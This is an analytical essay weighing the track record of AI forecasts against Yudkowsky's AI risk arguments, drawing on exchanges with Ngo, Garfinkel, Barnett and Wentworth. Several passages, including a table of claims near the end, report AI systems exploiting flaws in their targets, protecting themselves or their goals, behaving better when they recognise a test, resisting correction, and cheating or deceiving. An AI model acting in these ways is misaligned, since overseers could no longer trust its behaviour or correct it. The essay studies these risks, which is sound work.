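The famous failures are not a random sample. Dreyfus collected broken promises to criticise the field, and Garfinkel deliberately chose Yudkowsky's poor predictions. In a footnote to *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel writes that cherry-picking is normally bad even when the writer admits to it, but he hopes it is fair in this case because Yudkowsky often draws attention to his own successes.

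Quoting failed forecasts more often than successful ones can distort the record badly. Suppose 50 out of 100 confident forecasts came true, and later writers quote 40 of the failures but only ten of the successes. A reader who relies on the quotations will think 80 per cent failed. Vague forecasts bias the record in the other direction, because they can't be scored and so never appear among the failures.

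The failures are also less independent than they look. Lenat, Bar-Hillel and the young Yudkowsky held very different views, but all three expected people to supply something that training later supplied. If one mistaken assumption ruined all three forecasts, they are closer to one failure than to three. Whether they count against a present argument depends partly on whether it relies on the same assumption. Yudkowsky's plan for a seed AI relied on it, but the claim that training may give an AI goals its developers never chose does not, because that claim assumes that training produces much that nobody wrote.

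The first premise is still roughly right about forecasts that set a date or declared something impossible, but it is much less secure as a claim about every prediction derived from a theory of intelligence.

### Choosing the reference class

The second premise puts the risk arguments in a reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster uses to estimate how a new case will turn out. The arguments belong to several such classes with different track records. Forecasts that machines would eventually acquire some human ability have mostly come true, though often decades late. Predictions that machines would exploit flaws in the targets they are given have done well. Predictions of sudden, local leaps in AI have done badly so far.

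Garfinkel suggests starting instead from the average opinion of intelligent people who have spent a reasonable amount of time on AI risk. He warns that this group may overestimate the danger, presumably because people who find the arguments convincing are more likely to keep studying them. In 2022 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low to middle single-digit percentage, which he still called "extremely high".

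There is no rule for choosing the correct reference class. It is more useful to ask which premises failed in the past and whether the new argument depends on any of them. This takes more work than counting failures, but it rightly gives different answers for different parts of the risk argument.

### Predicting the outcome but not the route

Many failed forecasts were wrong only about a date or a method. Simon was right that a computer would become chess champion, but wrong about when. Leonardo da Vinci was right that people could build flying machines, since birds can fly, although successful aircraft do not flap their wings as his designs did.

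Yudkowsky and his colleagues say their forecast is about the outcome. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website for the book he wrote with Nate Soares of MIRI, relies on their usual comparison with chess, where a much stronger player's victory is easier to predict than its moves.

Physics has clearer examples. An atom with a half-life of one minute has an even chance of surviving the first minute, but only about a one in a billion billion (2⁻⁶⁰) chance of surviving an hour. The theory that makes its decay within the hour almost certain also predicts what happens before then. Half of a large sample should remain after one minute and a quarter after two. Similarly, an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where telescopes should find it next week.

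Barnett has objected to MIRI that a model good enough to justify near-certainty about doom should also yield some new predictions about what will happen first. He also questioned the assumptions behind the chess comparison. The rules of chess provide for two players, make one side's gain the other's loss, and define winning. Nobody has shown that people and AI systems will be in that position, or that the AI will want to win.

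Barnett accepted that superintelligence is possible and could be dangerous. He objected to estimates above 80 per cent for the chance of human extinction this century if governments do not halt AI development. Such an estimate includes a deadline and depends on what developers learn along the way, so it is partly a forecast of how AI development will proceed.

### Ngo's request for advance predictions

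In 2021, Ngo challenged Yudkowsky's reliance on abstract arguments about AI risk. He pointed out that Yudkowsky, in his earlier debate with Hanson, had concentrated on AI that improves itself and had not foreseen how far developers would get by scaling. Ngo suspected that Yudkowsky was now trusting another abstraction too much.

Ngo and Yudkowsky drew different lessons from the mistake. Yudkowsky said that his argument had not been refuted, because it concerned what happens once an AI is capable enough, and other things had happened first. He compared this to a company that worries about serving a million users and then collapses because it cannot hire enough programmers. Its ideas about serving those users may still have been sound. Ngo replied that such an argument becomes a forecast only if one adds the premise that nothing else will break the abstraction or make it much less relevant.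 Yudkowsky agreed and said that people should learn to state such premises explicitly.

That premise is an auxiliary assumption, and today's risk argument also depends on it. The argument could be sound about an AI that pursues a goal single-mindedly and still mislead us if developers first build very capable systems of some other kind. Yudkowsky thought it entirely reasonable to expect another surprising revolution in AI, but unreasonable to count on one that happened to make AI safe. He put the chance of being saved by what he called a "miracle" at less than 10 per cent. Much of his pessimism came from thinking that people were unprepared to take advantage of one.

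Ngo then turned to expected utility theory, which Yudkowsky relies on to describe capable minds. The theory describes an agent that gives every outcome a value, called its utility, and chooses the action with the highest average:

EU(action) = Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome).

People whose choices do not fit any such formula can end up worse off. Suppose a man will pay a penny to exchange an apple for a banana, another to exchange the banana for a pear, and a third to exchange the pear for the apple. A trader can repeat this cycle and keep taking his money. Yudkowsky infers that a mind good at achieving things will make choices that come close to fitting such a formula.

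Ngo asked what this theory had successfully predicted. Yudkowsky answered that people want some things more than others, think some events are more likely than others, and combine the two when they act. For example, he said, if a regulation stops someone from making money one way, she will look for another. Ngo said any theory can yield predictions like these. He accepted that known facts are evidence, but said people easily exaggerate how well a beautiful theory fits what they already know. He thought a theory this deep should also reveal something unexpected.

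Yudkowsky compared the demand to rejecting evolutionary psychology because its most basic prediction, that people enjoy sex, is too obvious to count. He added that we have only two major examples of general optimisation to learn from, natural selection and human beings, and that anyone who declines to generalise from them will in practice rely on another, unstated theory. He said he would love to have a theory with detailed, confirmed predictions, but he did not have one and thought he had already allowed for that. If his case had been as strong as thermodynamics, he would have dismissed safe AI as impossible, like a perpetual motion machine, instead of advising people to stay alert for a miracle.

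The obvious facts Yudkowsky listed support the theory as a rough description of people, though people pursue many things at once and some willingly accept correction. The risk argument needs the stronger claim that a much more capable mind will pursue its goals more rigidly and resist being changed, and those facts provide little evidence about that.

Ngo clarified his request in the comments, saying that he wanted to distinguish precise abstractions from suggestive metaphors. Money flows and markets can be turbulent, but that does not mean fluid dynamics can predict the economy. Expected utility theory is precise in artificial problems, but Ngo doubted that anyone had made it precise enough elsewhere to be proved wrong. Yudkowsky replied that Ngo was confusing a piece of mathematics with a law of nature. One should ask whether the planets move as a particular set of equations requires, not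 whether calculus is impressive enough to predict them. This correction is useful, but someone still has to show that trained neural networks approximate the mathematics in the ways the risk argument needs.

dxu, another commenter, defended deep theories more generally. Once you understand that conservation of energy follows from a symmetry in the laws of physics, you can no longer coherently imagine a universe like ours without it. A critic must then find a specific difference between AI and the cases the theory already covers, and show that it matters. Ngo thought this put the burden of proof in the wrong place, because people could offer equally grand theories linking AI to capitalism or to symbolic logic. Such theories are flexible enough to fit most outcomes. If AI killed everyone, for example, a believer in the first could call it the final stage of capitalism's growing destructiveness.

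Ngo added that Yudkowsky should trust his own intuitions, but he was asking what outsiders should believe if they lack the time to absorb the whole theory. Ngo is right about these outsiders, who include most people who have to form an opinion about AI risk.

### Yudkowsky's guesses about the near future

Yudkowsky did make some guesses about what would happen before the end. He said he would not be surprised by online companions that held impressively humanlike conversations, and these soon became common. He expected economic output to stay on its previous trend until the world ended, which has been right so far. He also expected AI to kill everyone before self-driving cars were on the market, though he later weakened this to a very tentative guess. By 2025, passengers in several American cities were paying for rides in driverless cars.

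The prediction about mathematics was a clearer success. Ngo predicted that "math is like go and therefore can be done shallowly", meaning without the kind of thought that would make an AI dangerous. Yudkowsky shared his sense that mathematics was shallower than science. The AI-written proofs of late 2026 fit this view well, but they cannot favour either man's theory over the other's because the two had agreed.

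These guesses are respectable, but none of them tests expected utility theory. The guesses about AI companions and economic output came mainly from Yudkowsky's view that regulation, not technology, was holding the economy back. Unlike houses and medicines, AI companions didn't need anyone's approval.

### A prediction about bacteria

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, answered Ngo's request with a prediction about bacteria. He said he had seen no data on whether it was true.

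Bacteria can often turn one substance into another and back again. Suppose turning A into B uses a unit of ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, and turning B back into A recovers nothing. A cell that does both at once wastes a unit of ATP on each round trip. It should therefore suppress one reaction, depending on which substance it has more of.

You might expect this without knowing any utility theory, but Wentworth's general version is less obvious. He predicted that at any given time you could assign a value to every substance in the cell so that the cell suppresses every reaction whose ingredients are worth more than its products. Let a, b and e be the values of A, B and ATP. The cell should make B only if a + e ≤ b, and make A only if b ≤ a. If it did both, then a + e ≤ a, so ATP would be worth nothing. With two reactions this only repeats the first prediction, but a bacterium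 has hundreds, and a single list of values has to work for all of them.

Ngo called this a very useful example. Wentworth had said that exceptions would probably show the cell using resources for some purpose that biologists had not yet understood. Cells do sometimes burn energy to hold a concentration steady or to be able to respond quickly. But Wentworth's claim bothered another commenter, who thought it sounded as if nothing the bacteria did could count against the theory. Wentworth replied that the claim was itself a prediction, and that if biologists investigated an exception and found no such purpose, that would be very strong evidence against the theory.

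Astronomers used the same kind of fallback to explain unexpected deviations in the orbits of Uranus and Mercury, and it worked only for Uranus. The fallback is fair if people agree beforehand on what would count as a purpose, because an ingenious biologist can think of a use for almost anything a cell does.

Even a complete success would lend little support to the risk argument. Wentworth distinguishes using resources consistently from pursuing goals, and he thinks either can occur without the other. A bacterium that wasted no resources, for example, would still have no plans involving people.

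### A worked discount

Suppose a reader accepts that the risk theory deserves a discount. To find out how large a risk remains, she needs the chance t that the theory is right and the risk q if it is wrong. If the theory implies a risk of 95 per cent, then

risk = 0.95t + q(1 − t).

Suppose theories of this kind are right 20 per cent of the time, and she would otherwise put the risk at 10 per cent. Her combined estimate is then (0.2 × 0.95) + (0.8 × 0.10), or 27 per cent. That is far below 95 per cent but nearly three times 10 per cent. If she would otherwise put the risk at 30 per cent, the combined estimate is 43 per cent.

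| Chance that the theory is right | Risk otherwise 1% | Risk otherwise 10% | Risk otherwise 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 14% | 33% |
| 20% | 20% | 27% | 43% |
| 40% | 39% | 44% | 56% |

These inputs are only illustrations, and t cannot be reliably estimated from the history. The value of q should be the reader's estimate assuming the theory is false. If her 10 per cent already includes some belief in the theory, she will count that belief twice.

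Doubting the theory can never bring the result below q. An inspector's poor record is a reason to doubt his warning that a bridge is about to collapse, but showing that the bridge is sound requires evidence about the bridge itself. Similarly, a reader who wants to conclude that AI is safe needs evidence that makes q low, such as a training method that reliably produces the intended behaviour.

The opposite mistake is to assume that because a forecast is uncertain, everything will be fine. Astral Codex Ten calls this the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy. Some critics of Cotra's projection made this mistake. They were right that her model might be wrong, but its largest error had made human-level AI look further away than it does now.

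In the discussion of Garfinkel's post, Ngo made a similar calculation about how far to trust Yudkowsky. He supposed that Yudkowsky gave the main claims behind his research a 90 per cent chance of being true, while Ngo gave them 10 per cent. Halving Yudkowsky's figure to correct for overconfidence, then giving it 30 per cent of the weight, produces 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1, or about 20 per cent. Ngo thought the difference between 10 and 20 per cent would seldom change a decision about which AI safety research to fund.

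Another commenter replied that the differences are far larger when people compare AI with other dangers. If AI is 99.99 per cent certain to kill everyone, preventing a pandemic that could end humanity matters in only one possible future out of 10,000. If the risk from AI is 27 per cent, preventing the pandemic matters in 7,300 out of 10,000. The discount therefore greatly changes how people should divide their efforts, even though 27 per cent is still an alarming risk.

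### Applying the record to reassuring theories

Theories that AI cannot become dangerous also deserve less confidence. Bar-Hillel, Dreyfus and LeCun each argued that a type of machine could not do something it later did. The claim that language models will never be dangerous because they only predict text, or because they cannot really plan, is the same kind of forecast. So is LeCun's statement that a hard take-off is utterly impossible. Suppose a reassuring theory implies a risk of 0.1 per cent, and the estimated risk is 10 per cent if the theory is wrong. If such theories are also right 20 per cent of the time, the overall estimate is about 8 per cent.

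The record also counts against theories that present methods cannot make AI safe. Yudkowsky expects that training an AI to accept correction will seem to work on weaker systems and then fail on one powerful enough to matter. This resembles the older claims that training on examples could not teach a network grammar or common sense. But good behaviour is harder to verify than a skill such as translation, because an AI that behaves well because it has recognised a test looks just like one that always behaves well. Training's success at teaching skills is therefore weaker evidence about whether it can teach an AI to care about people.

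Yudkowsky complained in 2021 that people demand advance predictions selectively. When Ngo brought up Christiano's essay arguing for gradual progress, Yudkowsky asked whether Ngo had examined its predictions as strictly as Yudkowsky's. The question was fair, although Christiano offered that same year to bet on almost anything.

### Claims with and without observations behind them

The record of failed predictions should lower our confidence most in claims that rest on theory alone. The usual case for AI risk combines several claims with very different support.

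| Claim | Support by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI systems exploit flaws in their targets | Many observations, in tests and outside them |
| They try to protect themselves or their goals | Contrived experiments and occasional unprompted reasoning |
| They behave better when they recognise a test | A few tentative results |
| A capable enough AI will pursue its goals rigidly and resist correction | Mostly theory |
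| Safety methods that work on weaker systems will all fail at a single sharp threshold | Theory and an analogy with human evolution |

The last claim matters to anyone who thinks disaster is nearly certain, because if safety methods fail gradually, developers have a chance to notice and correct the failures while the systems are still too weak to do great harm.

In a later session with Ngo, Yudkowsky argued that complicated systems often contain thresholds, and that people imagine a smooth history of AI only because they do not yet know the details. He said humans crossed a threshold when they acquired language or culture, so he expected AI to have some strange thresholds of its own. Ngo replied that culture had such a sudden effect because there was no other intelligent species to learn it from. He expected each new AI ability to have a more gradual effect because AI is developing among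 people, who can do whatever the machines cannot yet do.

Other technologies give Ngo some support. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, the researcher Carl Shulman cites a large search by AI Impacts for sudden jumps in measures of technological progress. He says that even with nuclear weapons, an extreme case, the big gains in military power per dollar came with the hydrogen bomb and over the following decade. Measured progress in computer hardware, game-playing programs and standard AI tests has been quite continuous.

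A smooth trend can produce a sudden change in what a system can do. Suppose a task requires 100 correct steps in a row. If the error rate per step falls from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the chance of completing the task rises from 0.6 per cent to 61 per cent. Abrupt new abilities are therefore quite plausible. But for there to be a single threshold for safety, the dangerous abilities must also arrive more or less together, at the point where the safety methods fail, without milder failures beforehand. Researchers have already observed milder failures, namely cheating and deception. These make the general worry about AI more credible, but they are evidence against the version in which nothing goes visibly wrong until it is too late.

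Yudkowsky's example of an ability beyond the threshold is making two strawberries that are identical down to their cells. He thinks that the first AI able to invent the technology for this would also be able to end the world, so nobody can test the claim safely.

Yudkowsky was less definite about what would come before. Soares, who was moderating, suggested that Yudkowsky was confident there would be no long period of half-capable AI. Yudkowsky answered that such a period was "allowed". He later added that he would be very pleasantly surprised by five years in which people were actually using AI systems to raise world output dramatically. People can check this prediction about the period before. By late 2026 AI systems had proved famous conjectures and could often complete tasks that would take a programmer more than a day, which looks a good deal like half-capable AI. But they had not yet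 raised world output dramatically, so the five years may not have begun.
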